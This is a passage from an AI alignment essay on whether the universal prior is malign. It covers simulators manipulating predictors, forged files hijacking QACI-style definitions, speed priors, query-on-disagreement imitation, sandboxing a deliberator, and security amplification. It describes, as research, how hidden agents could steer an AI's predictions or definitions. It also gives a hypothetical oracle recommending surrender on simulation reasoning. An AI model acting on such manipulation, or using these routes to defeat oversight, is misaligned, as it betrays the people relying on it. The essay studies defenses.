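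Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets this condition for every such question at once, using a more general version of the fixed point theorem behind Christiano's function J. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) streamlines the proof in a study of players who may not know what game they are in. The 2015 paper also shows that if several agents use the oracle to choose their best actions, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. It suggests that a version of Solomonoff induction could use machines with access to the oracle as its hypotheses, so that a predictor could predict a world that includes the predictor itself, but it leaves the details to future work.

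In that setting, agents inside a hypothesis could ask about the deliberator, the prior and themselves. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought this might not help them. If they change their behavior in response to the oracle's predictions about them, the only consistent prediction may be random noise, as it is for the contrary machine. A message sent through the prior might then be noise as well. The defender replied that this is true only of some games. If only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent with everyone's incentives, the oracle narrows the possibilities by 99 bits, even though it can't determine which of the two will occur.

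Both points seem right. An agent and a deliberator trying to outguess each other may end up choosing at random, but if both would accept some outcome, the agent can get a definite message through. When there are several equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which one occurs. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model of agents trying to influence this sort of prior, so it isn't clear how much control such agents would have over it, but they would now be able to reason about it.

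### Is the prior simply right?

If the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose controllers are about to interfere, perhaps anyone with the same evidence should believe that too. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, used to hold this view. He thought the prior was working correctly, so it was a mistake to call a prediction an attack because it took simulators into account.

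He also doubted that the prior would predict much interference. He called the world that uses the prior Predictoria, and the world that tries to influence it Adversaria. Adding Adversaria to an explanation of Predictoria seemed to make it longer without predicting any past observation better. Different simulators would want to interfere at different times and in different ways, and each day without interference would be further evidence against them.

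Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, argued that Adversaria might add almost nothing to the program's length. Suppose both worlds have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. A program for the real Predictoria needs the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. A program for a simulated Predictoria needs the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. It doesn't have to describe the simulation technology, which develops as Adversaria's history unfolds. The passage of time needn't count against the simulators either, because once the moment for interfering in one simulation has passed, they can shut it down and start again from an untouched copy of Predictoria.

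Wyeth changed his mind after several conversations at an agent foundations conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, and published his new view in April 2025. He now thinks Solomonoff induction's prior wrongly leaves out the fact that anyone who predicts our universe is part of it and runs on something physical, such as a brain or a computer. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to something that thinks. Adversaria doesn't need most of these bits, because it only cares about places where somebody is making decisions.

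Someone who knows that the data are going into a predictor could rule out stars and dust clouds, and save the intended hypothesis those bits. The prior doesn't make this correction, but the agents do. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the same asymmetry, and adds that a large enough neural network could have this problem if it can simulate something like the Game of Life. So at least some of the weight on Adversaria comes from leaving out something we know, and the claim that the prior is simply right isn't fully correct.

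Wyeth didn't conclude that the prior is malign in practice. For the attack to work, Adversaria must be simple, and it must produce intelligent life early enough that specifying the right time doesn't take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care about other mathematical universes, have a lot of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with other worlds that have the same aim. Wyeth also found a reason the threat should eventually fade. Adversaria's program has to specify when to interfere, so interference is more likely at moments with short descriptions, and fewer than 2^31 moments (about two billion) can have descriptions of 30 bits or less. But 2^31 seconds is about 68 years, so the deliberator could wait a long time for the threat to fade.

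The problem of a predictor ignoring its own place in the world also arises outside this argument. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state related failures precisely and prove that they happen. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions, and focus on a version that treats its own actions as part of the data it predicts.

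### A problem for other reasoners too

Another reviewer of Xu's essay thought it was a mistake to blame the prior's peculiar idea of simplicity. The reviewer told a story about wizards who summon a being of enormous intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world. She quickly works out the laws of that world, but they don't explain why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. Then she realizes that many simple universes would contain people with a motive to simulate someone in her position, because she is about to make an important decision. The idea that she is in such a simulation explains her point of view so well that she believes it and starts doing what she thinks the simulators want.

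On this account, a reasoner is vulnerable, even if it doesn't use the universal prior, when it prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as what it must explain, and can work out what kinds of civilizations exist across possible universes. The milkmaid would be much less convinced, since nobody has a reason to simulate her. One reader couldn't imagine being 95% sure of an argument like this, and said it would certainly never persuade him to stab his family. The reviewer suggested imagining that the theory also explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, which would make it more believable, although we have no idea whether such a theory is possible.

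Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, leaves out the prior almost entirely. In the paper's example, humanity is in a dispute with neighboring aliens and has an honest, superintelligent oracle. People ask it how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in to the aliens' demands. By ordinary reasoning, war would go well and giving in would be terrible. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a moment like this takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It concludes that the typical simulator has values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would therefore show it an approving president if it recommended giving in. So it recommends giving in, and humanity loses the disputed planets.

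The oracle hasn't lied, and given its assumptions it may not have made a mistake. One problem is that it is in a different position from, say, a farmer whose planet the aliens take over. The farmer could reasonably say that nobody would simulate him in such detail just to influence an oracle, and the oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed. Matolcsi thinks the more important problem is that people asked about probabilities when they cared about consequences. Very little depends on the decision in a simulation that takes little compute, whereas in the real world it could affect a large part of the universe.

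Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations of the decision for every real one, and the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one:

| | War | Giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval in the real world | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of approval in a simulation | 0% | 100% |
| Overall chance of approval | 0.09% | 99.91% |
| Approval weighted by how much the decision matters | 900,000 | 101,000 |

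The oracle answers the question correctly, but the best decision is still war. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to his own life. He thinks he is quite likely to be in a short simulation whenever he writes about simulations, but he makes decisions mostly as if he weren't.

The argument uses the universal prior because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so you can't just count them. The prior gives more weight to oracles with shorter descriptions. Simulators therefore need only one simulation, if it is in a place that is very easy to describe. Matolcsi finds this way of weighting strange. He recalls a friend's remark that humans gained weight by making the hottest object in the known universe, because it made us easier to point to.

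His advice to weigh consequences would help the deliberator, but applying it is more complicated than in the story. The deliberator knows it is hypothetical, so it can't dismiss the simulation hypothesis as fanciful. Its conclusions might define U for a real AI, or they might only affect some agent's small simulation. Far more depends on its decision in the first case, so it should generally act as if that were true. But it still needs an accurate forecast of what will happen in that case, and a predictor that mixes all the cases together won't provide one. If the deliberator asks only what a group of wise people would conclude, the answer could already reflect what simulators want.

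### Refusing to reward manipulation

The agents simulate the deliberator because they expect to gain by changing what it does. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem might therefore be about decision theory. If the deliberator would behave the same way regardless, simulating it would be wasted effort, and the probability that the agents do so should fall to nearly zero. If the deliberator refused to cooperate, its belief that it was being manipulated would become false.

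Another commenter didn't think this was possible, because the deliberator needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose anything, and those beliefs come from the prior. The deliberator might find that its predictor now forecasts disaster after nearly every available action, with nothing to show that a malign hypothesis is responsible. It can't choose to dismiss its beliefs as manipulative, since that judgment is another belief and would also have to come from the prior.

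The suggestion seems to work better against some kinds of manipulation than others. If the deliberator concludes by its own reasoning that simulators will punish it unless it changes U, it can recognize this as an attempt to influence it and refuse, as it might refuse a threat from a simulated agent. But if the predictor falsely predicts that a thousand years of discussion would end in support of some moral theory, the deliberator has nothing to refuse, and would have to stop using the predictor for such questions or find out which hypotheses produced the answer. As with threats, refusing also deters the agents only if they can predict it, which may require simulating the deliberator.

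The 2024 critic also suggested that agents might leave the prior alone because they depend on it themselves. If everyone lives inside some program and uses the prior to work out which one, manipulating it makes the world more confusing for agents like the manipulators. An agent who expects similar minds to make similar choices would see that deciding to deceive others is in effect deciding to be deceived, and that they would all be better off if nobody did it. The person the critic was talking to expected the same result for a different reason. Sensible agents would know that others could tamper with the prior and wouldn't trust it without checking, so there would be nobody to fool.

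Neither version gives much protection to a deliberator with a true hypercomputer. The agents' restraint depends on being in the same position as their victims, but the agents are inside ordinary programs and the deliberator is outside them, using a machine the agents will never have. They could deceive it without expecting anyone to do the same to them. The critic had this kind of inequality in mind when he described a struggle between "conniving, computable mortals and overly-innocent, uncomputable angels". The deliberator would be in the angels' position, though it could be more wary than they are.

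A different prior wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A commenter on Wyeth's thread argued that any prior that gives some universe too much weight can be exploited from that universe. Its inhabitants could promise to run many simulations of the deliberator and reward it for helping them. Experience might not correct the error in time, because the deliberator might have to hand over control before it learned whether they would keep their promise. Wyeth thought this exaggerated the danger. Under the universal prior, running a trillion simulations doesn't make a hypothesis a trillion times more likely, since a program still has to pick out one of them. He also thought Adversaria would face the same practical obstacles under many other priors.

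### Does any of this matter without a hypercomputer?

In 2022 another skeptic used estimates to try to show that the prior wasn't malign. He expected to find too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to manipulate them from. To his surprise, he concluded that the prior was malign, but he also decided that this didn't matter much.

His estimate starts with someone who lives for 80 years and receives 10 million bits of sensory information per second, or about 10^16 bits in total. The Earth has around 10^51 electrons, so describing it directly would take far more bits than writing out everything the person ever senses. A program that simulates the whole universe might take only a few hundred bits, so picking out that person could take by far the most bits. He thought it might take around 10^8, because random quantum events keep producing slightly different versions of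 everyone.

Agents looking for users of the prior have to pick out the right universe and then the right user within it. If there has only ever been one user, the second step requires no extra information. If everybody uses the prior all the time, it requires as much information as picking out a person in the ordinary way, and the agents lose their advantage. But he thought they would regain it if the user was unusual, such as the first person to find a machine that calculates the prior and use it for a crucial decision.

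This probably understates the agents' difficulty. If quantum events produce many versions of everyone, they also produce many versions of the only user, and the agents have to choose between those too. But the general point still counts against the deliberator, which is about as unusual as a user can be. It couldn't hide by asking billions of trivial questions either, because the agents would concentrate on the questions that affect U.

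He thought the problem doesn't matter for AI safety because nobody has such a machine. Practical methods, such as training a neural network of fixed size, aren't influenced by programs they can't run. An AI might try to work out what the agents would want by abstract reasoning, but this seems extremely hard without running their universe. When someone suggested that agents in a simple universe would probably want simple things, he answered that our own universe is simple too. He could think of only a few cases where the agents' wishes might be obvious. For example, if you built a bomb that would destroy the universe when the predictor printed a 1, the agents would probably make it print a 0.

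Wyeth and Matolcsi also doubt that the argument has much practical importance, at least for now. The reviewer who told the story of the Holy One disagreed and expected any sufficiently powerful AI to be at risk if it tries to explain its own observations without treating itself as part of the world. Today's AI systems give little evidence either way, because the danger is supposed to appear only when a system can reason well about civilizations in other universes.

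The deliberator can't rely on most of these practical reassurances, because its designers gave it a hypercomputer so that it could run computations nobody else can, and those include the agents. It could still decide not to calculate the universal prior, or to do so only with a strict time limit, which would put it in much the same position as someone with an ordinary computer.

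## Can malign hypotheses be kept out of the tools and out of the definition?

A deliberator that declines to calculate the universal prior protects itself only from its own predictors. The designer has already used a prior to specify who the deliberator is. The 2012 construction uses one in the search for H, the simplest model that fits data about a person. QACI's definition gives weights to possible universes and to programs that might find the person's file in them. Even a careful deliberator can't correct a mistake in this specification, because the mistake determines who does the deliberating.

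*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), which appeared four months before the construction, discusses a danger of this kind, in which someone simulating a person could control what a formal definition of that person picks out. An early commenter on the construction suggested that the outer AI could ask the hypothetical person which universal prior to use. Asking might improve the AI's own reasoning, but it assumes that the definition already picks out the right person.

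### How a malign hypothesis could replace the person

Suppose agents in a simple universe simulate ours and copy the QACI file to a place that is easy to describe. A program might need fewer bits to find their copy than to find the real one. The definition would then insert its question into their copy and return whatever signed answer they had prepared, with no input from the person.

The agents could also simulate the person accurately but tamper with the question. QACI relies on people leaving notes for other runs of the same interval, so the agents might add a page of false notes that seem to come from an earlier run. The simulated person might reason well but would start from forged evidence.

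Leake and Persson's definition includes several defenses against finding the wrong file or the wrong answer. It looks for two other large files, one created before the question file and one created afterward but before the AI's launch. These could contain a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and an explanation of the plan, so few places would match by chance. When a program finds several matches within a universe, the definition favors the ones closest in time, which makes it harder for a later AI to fill the future with forged answers. The definition also gives less weight to programs that take a long time to find the file, and the signature on the answer has to take long enough to compute that a program computing it would get little weight.

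These defenses work better against accidents than against agents who know about them. Agents with a whole universe's history to work in can copy all three files and compute the signature themselves, and a program that reads the finished forgery doesn't have to repeat their work.

Leake distinguishes naive mistakes, where the definition selects a random place that happens to fit, from adversarial ones, which would mostly come from alien superintelligences or from AIs on Earth. Leake hopes the naive mistakes will average out, since they should pull in different directions, but adversarial mistakes needn't. For those, Leake hopes that the people deliberating inside QACI will develop a decision theory that deals with them, which only helps if enough of the weight is on hypotheses where the real people are deliberating. Leake also wanted a physicist to check whether quantum mechanics would let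 aliens forge any file, since every possible string might appear in some branch of a quantum universe.

### Averaging the hypotheses or picking one

QACI looks for the action with the best average score across its hypotheses, because Leake argues that settling on the most probable account of the person too early throws away the uncertainty about what the person would want. Suppose the most probable hypothesis has 40% of the weight and gives action A a score of 1 and action B a score of 0.9, while the other hypotheses give A a 0 and B a 0.9. A scores higher under the most probable hypothesis, but its average is only 0.4, compared with 0.9 for B.

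The critic who raised the problem about Tarski's theorem thought averaging might be dangerous. If malign hypotheses hold 5% of the weight, which the critic considered a conservative figure, their scoring functions influence the average and therefore the action. The critic suggested instead drawing one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and taking the best action under it. This has a 95% chance of serving the real person and a 5% chance of serving the malign agents completely.

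Which rule is safer depends on the scale of the scores. The last row of this table removes the upper limit of 1:

| Action | Score from the real person (95% of the weight) | Score from malign agents (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's preferred plan | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The agents' preferred plan | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| The agents' preferred plan, with no limit on scores | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

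If scores have no limit, the agents win by giving their plan a huge score, so averaging is certain to fail where random choice would have worked 95% of the time. QACI rules this out by requiring scores between 0 and 1.

Even with that limit, the agents can decide the outcome with only 5% of the weight. Suppose the person is cautious and scores the better plan 0.52 and the agents' plan 0.50, while the agents score them 0 and 1. The weighted averages are 0.494 and 0.525, so the agents' plan wins. The agents can overrule the person whenever the person's scores for two plans differ by less than 1/19, or about 0.053. The person could protect against this by scoring every disaster near 0 and everything acceptable near 1. But that leaves little room to distinguish a good future from a wonderful one, so the agents could decide between those.

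Leake has suggested several ways to stop extreme scores from counting too much. For example, they could be treated as less probable, or each scoring function could get a fixed number of votes to be distributed among the actions. Another option is something like quadratic voting, where each additional vote for the same option uses more credits. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with Rose bargaining, a rule for combining preferences that is meant to prevent anyone from gaining by making threats, but they present this as a possibility rather than a settled part of the definition.

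Random choice has its own problems, one of which is that it doesn't cancel out naive mistakes. If 60% of the weight were on random places, 35% on the real person and 5% on malign agents, an average might still follow the person, because the random scores would mostly cancel. A random draw would produce nonsense 60% of the time. The critic preferred to draw once and keep that hypothesis. If the AI drew again for every decision, the chance of never drawing a malign hypothesis would be below one half after 14 decisions and about 0.6% after 100.

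I think averaging bounded scores is better if the malign share is around 5%, mainly because a certain but modest loss of influence seems preferable to a one in twenty chance of losing all of it. But neither rule helps if the shares are reversed. In the earlier invented example, where the malign hypothesis has 2^90 times the weight of the intended one, the person would have almost no influence on the average and almost no chance of being drawn, so the prior would have to change.

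One advantage of the 2012 construction's rule of keeping only the simplest model is that a malign hypothesis longer than the honest model has no influence on H. In an average over models, a malign hypothesis 10 bits longer would still have about a thousandth of the honest model's weight.

### Telling the predictor where it is

Wyeth thought the problem was that Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that its data are going into a predictor, while the agents exploit that fact. An obvious repair is to include this fact. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, examined how well this would work.

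In her example, which is close to the deliberator's situation, a person will sit in a sealed room and think for a year, and we want a predictor to predict now what they will write. A naturalized predictor, one that treats itself as part of the world, would estimate which of all the predictors that have received these data it might be. The plain hypothesis then no longer needs extra bits to explain why the data don't come from inside a star.

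The agents could respond by building predictors, a tactic Taylor calls simulation warfare. Suppose alien civilizations guess our data, build 1,000 naturalized predictors that receive the same data, and follow the data with a manipulative message. If our predictor assigns equal probability to being each of the 1,001 predictors, including the original, it assigns a 99.9% probability to seeing the message next.

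A rule that the predictor should ignore simulations, because simulated people aren't real, wouldn't exclude physical planets built for the same purpose. Aliens with the resources of many galaxies could build planets like ours, which Taylor calls zoos, and use tiny robots to change what the person in the room writes.

Another approach weights each predictor by how much of the universe its users' decisions will affect. Our Earth might affect far more than any zoo does. But the designer has to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter. If the rule overvalues some worthless region of space, the aliens can give the zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting this right before having a working predictor, and reported that Christiano was too.

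One commenter thought nobody would have to write down these weights, because an agent with the right values would automatically care most about the cases where its decisions matter most. The idea resembles Matolcsi's advice to weigh consequences, but the commenter saw that it only moves the problem to how the AI gets its values. If the AI learns them by predicting a person, aliens who corrupt the predictions also corrupt the values. This applies here, because predictions about the deliberator are supposed to determine what the outer AI values.

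### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has tried to build the predictor's place in the world into the theory from the start. She described the approach to Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

The first part of the theory, infra-Bayesianism, deals with worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely. An ordinary Bayesian has a single probability distribution, but an infra-Bayesian can use a set of them, judge each action by the distribution under which it does worst, and choose the action with the best worst-case result. Suppose an agent sees a string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable rule and the odd-numbered bits could be anything. A Bayesian who models the odd bits as fair coin flips may be wrong about them, and that mistake can prevent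 it from learning the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can learn the rule without making any assumptions about the odd bits.

The second part, physicalism, changes what a hypothesis describes. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis needs both laws of physics and bridge rules, which translate the state of the physical world into, say, the pixels of a particular camera. Kosoy gives the example of somebody throwing a towel over the camera. A physicist would find it absurd that this could affect the laws of nature. But for an ordinary predictor, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly more complicated than "the laws stay the same", because a black image is so easy to describe.

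A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole world from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that world where the code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. This removes the need for a long, arbitrary bridge rule that could give simulators their advantage.

Kosoy sees an AI falling for the simulators as a failure to agree. A person and an AI can live in the same world and see the same evidence, but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation, because it gives special status to its own point of view. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, in which case this couldn't happen. The conjecture wouldn't seem to exclude aliens in our own universe who really do run copies of the AI's code, since the code would then be running there too.

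Using physicalism to define the deliberator would be harder than using it in a predictor. The AI can look for its own code because it has a copy, but nobody has the source code of a person. The search for H was supposed to find a model of the person. A definition might instead look for the AI's code and work outward to its user. Leake's proposed successor to QACI takes a similar approach.

Giving the deliberator a very powerful computer creates another difficulty. The Solomonoff-based agent AIXI is uncomputable, so its source code as an ordinary program would be infinitely long, and no ordinary hypothesis can contain it. Kosoy notes that AIXI becomes a short program on a computer with a halting oracle. The deliberator could therefore use a physicalist predictor that calls an oracle, but only if its hypotheses can call one too, which would also give an oracle to any agents inside them.

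### Ruling out simulators

A more direct approach is to remove the simulators from the prior. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study the simple laws that produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds would want and how many resources they would have. Someone with this knowledge could estimate which simulators are likely and engineer an "atheist prior" that leaves them out. Kosoy thinks this might be very difficult in practice. She also warns that the knowledge could be dangerous, and that we would have to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

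A deliberator with a hypercomputer could do metacosmology by experiment, running every program up to some length to see which ones contain civilizations. But it would have to examine the agents in those civilizations to exclude them, and they could influence what it sees. An atheist prior might also exclude the truth, since Christiano's deliberator really is in an artificial environment.

A milder version gives the intended hypothesis more weight by shortening it. The commenter who discussed values suggested letting hypotheses refer in few bits to the AI's own source code and to a supplied model of physics. Suppose that in the earlier example this cuts the intended hypothesis from 250 bits to 70, with 10 for physics and 60 to locate the data. It then easily outweighs the 160-bit malign hypothesis. But aliens who live under our own laws of physics could use the same shortcuts. If their hypothesis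 needs 10 bits for physics, 10 for an output channel and 30 to choose a target, its total is 50, and it still has about a million times the weight of the intended one. The commenter expected this step only to bring the intended hypothesis into the same range as the malign ones, not to be enough by itself.

### Penalizing slow programs

Simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so a prior that favors fast programs might get rid of the agents. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a speed prior in 2002. In a simplified version, a program of l bits that runs for t steps has this weight:

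weight = 2^−l / t

Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Under this penalty, even a program that runs for 10^120 steps loses only about 399 bits. Describing a brain directly could take far more than 399 bits, since a brain has something like 10^14 connections and each would need at least one bit. So a short program that simulates a whole universe to get one person's brain could still have vastly more weight than a fast program that describes the brain directly.

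The penalty also applies to the intended hypothesis if it simulates our universe from the beginning. The penalty would cancel a 90-bit advantage only if the malign hypothesis took about 10^27 times as many steps as the intended one. It might, because it has to run a universe in which agents evolve and then simulate ours. But the agents only need a good approximation of what one person will do, while the intended hypothesis computes every star. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a proposal for a safe general AI, Christiano made the related argument that simulated aliens could convert simple models of the world into fast approximations of them.

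Taylor had a different reason to doubt that a speed prior would work. A hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the aliens if it can reason about them. It could contain a compact, efficient reasoner that knows our physics, estimates the chance that the Earth is in a zoo, and predicts accordingly. One reader objected that the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what message they would send. That seems right if the message has to be exact, but a reasoner could assign some probability to a guess.

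A much harsher penalty might keep malign hypotheses out. Taylor mentions Christiano's view that a neural network is probably benign if it has no weight sharing, meaning it never uses the same learned number in two places. Training must then set a separate number for every step of the computation, so the network can't simulate a universe by learning one short rule and applying it over and over.

It would be hard to find H this way. A model of a person also has to apply the same rules at every moment. If each moment had its own numbers, recordings of a real brain could set the numbers for the recorded period, but nothing could set them for the thousand years of deliberation that follow. A compromise would let the model reuse its rules over time, but only within a fixed structure that resembles a brain. The designer would then have to trust that this structure is accurate and that it can't contain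 an unwanted reasoner.

If slow programs have no influence only because nobody can run them, a hypercomputer would give them influence. A penalty written into the prior would still apply, because the formula gives a slow program the same small weight on any machine. QACI uses penalties like this. Leake and Persson divide by the running time of the programs that find the file, and they give later moments in a universe less weight, falling roughly as the inverse square of the number of steps. Agents who appear after a thousand times as many steps would lose about 20 bits, which helps but is much less than 90.

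### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a method in 2021 that doesn't require the correct hypothesis to have the most weight. Their program imitates a person, and can ask that person what to do whenever it is unsure. It works like this:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the person by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least some small fraction α of the total for itself and everything ranked above it.
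2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it.
3. Take the action with that lowest probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

Suppose three leading hypotheses give a 90%, 80% and 10% chance that the person would answer yes. The lowest probability is 10% for yes and 10% for no, so the program answers yes 10% of the time, answers no 10% of the time, and asks the person the other 80%. If the person's answers eventually eliminate the third hypothesis, the program will answer yes 80% of the time, answer no 10% of the time, and ask the other 10%.

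As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the program never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would. Cohen and his coauthors use this to bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge, including a disaster that nobody thought to describe. They also prove that the program queries the person less and less often. A malign hypothesis can predict correctly for years, but when it predicts an action that is very unlikely under the true hypothesis, the disagreement makes the program query the person instead of acting, and the answer counts as evidence against the malign hypothesis.

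The number of questions depends on how far behind the true hypothesis is. If a malign hypothesis has 2^90 times the weight of the true one, α has to be below about 2^−90 to keep the true one among the leaders. The leaders might then include about 2^90 other hypotheses, and in the worst case each could require its own question. At one question per second, that would take nearly three billion times the age of the universe. If the true hypothesis is only 20 bits behind, as in the example with the supplied physics, the worst case is about a million questions, which would take someone about two years at one a minute around the clock. The method is therefore much more useful after another repair has brought the hypotheses' weights close together.

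It also needs someone who can answer. If the deliberator wants to predict its own choices or a colleague's, it can ask. But to learn what a group of wise people would conclude after deliberating for a thousand years, it has to let them deliberate for that long. A hypercomputer could run a model of the group and get the answer immediately, but then the deliberator wouldn't need the predictor and would only need to know that the model contained the right people.

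The definition has the same difficulty, because it has to specify the deliberator before anyone can consult it. The designer can ask the real person questions, but the answers rule out only hypotheses that deviate before the hypothetical deliberation begins.

The commenter who wanted to supply the physics suggested using only what the hypotheses agree about. An AI that learns values from a person could ignore the periods where the hypotheses predict different behavior, and learn what the person is trying to achieve in the meantime. The outer AI might learn from this to keep the person safe, informed and in control for the next few years. It wouldn't learn U, which depends on the conclusions of a deliberation that no one has observed.

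## Can the deliberator be protected by limiting what it reads?

Better priors would make some predictions safer, but the deliberator would still read essays that a search had picked out and books from simulated planets. Another defense is to run those programs unchanged in a sandbox, which lets a computation affect the deliberator only through a specified, limited output. Web browsers use sandboxes to run code from unfamiliar websites, and attackers sometimes escape them by exploiting faults in the browser or the processor. The computer in Christiano's 2012 construction is a mathematical definition and can't have such faults, so a computation can harm the deliberator only through what the deliberator reads.

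### Could the computer affect the person in some other way?

One reader of the construction suspected that specifying an "idealized and unbounded computer" might be as hard as building a safe oracle. The computer might modify the person to make something easier to explain, or create minds that the person would object to. It might even escape the hypothetical setting through the outer AI, which has to think about it.

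Christiano answered that the definition only has to give the input and output of an idealized machine running some simple program. Such a machine isn't trying to explain anything, so it has no reason to modify its user. The reader accepted this, but noted that the people inside would then have to build a safe oracle themselves without accidentally creating a dangerous AI first.

The worry about the outer AI may still apply, because a sandbox around the deliberator doesn't limit what the outer AI thinks about. The outer AI doesn't run the deliberation, but if it reasons about it in enough detail to work out the text of a harmful message, it has in effect read the message. However, it probably wouldn't fall for the same arguments as a person, and it could often predict a conclusion without reconstructing the text.

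The sandbox also becomes harder to maintain once the deliberator builds itself a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues. A copy of the person in a simulated garden gets everything it sees and hears from a program, at perhaps 10 million bits per second. Limiting the answers on a terminal to 20 bits would do little to protect that copy if the sandboxed computations could also send it messages through the garden. The garden would have to come from a program that the deliberator understands and that takes no input from those computations. The colleagues would need the same limits, because one misled colleague could persuade the others.

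### Counting the possible answers

A 20-bit answer has about a million possible values. Before running the program, the deliberator could consider each value and decide whether reading it would be safe. Christiano estimated that someone who spends 30 seconds on each message and works 40 hours a week could review about 200,000 a year, and a team of ten could review about 2 million.

| Length of answer | Possible values | Words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | Time for ten people to review them all |
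|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 or 2 | 6 months |
| 27 bits | 130 million | 2 | 67 years |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 7 | 6 × 10^23 years |

A deliberator with a hypercomputer could run 10^30 copies of itself to do the reviewing. But it couldn't read 10^30 reports, so it would need a program to summarize them, and would then have to trust the summary.

Short answers also give a search fewer messages to choose from. If one message in 2^40 is harmful and the harmful ones are scattered at random, the chance that at least one 20-bit message is harmful is about one in a million. About 2^60 of the possible 100-bit messages would be harmful.

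However, a short answer can still be wrong. The deliberator might ask whether a wise community would end up accepting some moral theory. If agents inside the program want the deliberator to accept that theory, they only need to control one bit. By reviewing the possible answers beforehand, the deliberator can learn what it would do after a "yes", but not whether "yes" is true. The limit protects the deliberator from text that overwhelms its judgment, but protects it much less from misplaced trust.

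A series of short answers can also carry a long message. Ten answers of 10 bits each can carry a 100-bit message if the programs know what the deliberator has already read. Reviewing each answer separately doesn't cover all the possible sequences of answers. A limit on the total number of bits would solve this, but with a limit of 27 bits the deliberator would learn very little in a thousand years. It could instead have a new copy of itself read each answer, with no memory of the other answers, and find some way to combine the copies' conclusions.

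### Making harmful messages harder to find

Christiano worked on a version of this idea for AI systems made of many copies of one person, or of a program trained to imitate them. He wanted the copies to be honest, volunteer useful information and follow instructions. A copy might fail to do this by chance, for instance because it feels an irresistible urge to do harm one day in every million. A large group can handle such failures, since two copies are unlikely to have the urge at once. But if a clever argument convinces one copy to sabotage the group, it will convince the others too.

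Security amplification is the problem of combining copies of a system into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. He wants each round to multiply this difficulty, with the groups from one round becoming the members of the next. Doubling the difficulty every round would increase it about a trillionfold after forty rounds, while adding the original amount each time would make it only 41 times greater.

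The process has to work without anyone discovering the weaknesses, because the attacker may be smarter than the group. It also has to start with a fairly secure person. Christiano thinks the approach probably can't help if random inputs often cause failures.

### Meta-execution

His proposed method, meta-execution, divides a question among copies of the person so that no copy has to see all of it. A message contains a few words and some labels that stand for other messages. For example, one copy might see "What is the smallest number in the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]?" The copy can open a label, create another copy, send a message to a copy and see its reply, or give an answer and stop.

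The first copy could ask a second for the smallest number in [purple] and get back the label [red]. It could then ask a third whether [green] or [red] is smaller, and reply with the label of the smaller one. It would have found the smallest number without seeing any of the numbers. The process starts with a budget of, say, a billion operations, and each copy gives part of its budget to the copies it asks for help.

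Christiano tests the idea on a person who fails on seeing, or even thinking of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". The copies could treat a sentence containing it as "the sentence with list of words [x]", and a different copy could look at each word. Another copy could then work with the meaning, expressed as a claim that something lacks some property, without ever reading the phrase. The copies can't avoid the phrase on purpose, because nobody knows it is dangerous, but they can vary their own wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to get them to produce one particular odd phrase.

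A designer could limit Christiano's function J to handling a few words and labels at a time, instead of files of up to a gigabyte. The virus V would then have to fit into those few words, or the copies would have to assemble it from harmless pieces.

### The complexity argument

Suppose every question has a measurable complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest message that is harmful to one person, and let k_0 be the complexity below which the group no longer divides questions. If k_0 is lower than k_A, the group can divide any input of complexity k_A or more into pieces that are all simpler than k_A, and therefore safe. The simplest message that is harmful to the group must then be more complex than the simplest one that is harmful to a single member. Building groups out of groups should raise this minimum harmful complexity each time.

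Christiano lists five things this argument needs:

1. a procedure for dividing questions
2. a suitable measure of complexity
3. a reason to think that every question above k_0 divides into strictly simpler ones
4. a reason to think that every question below k_0 is safe
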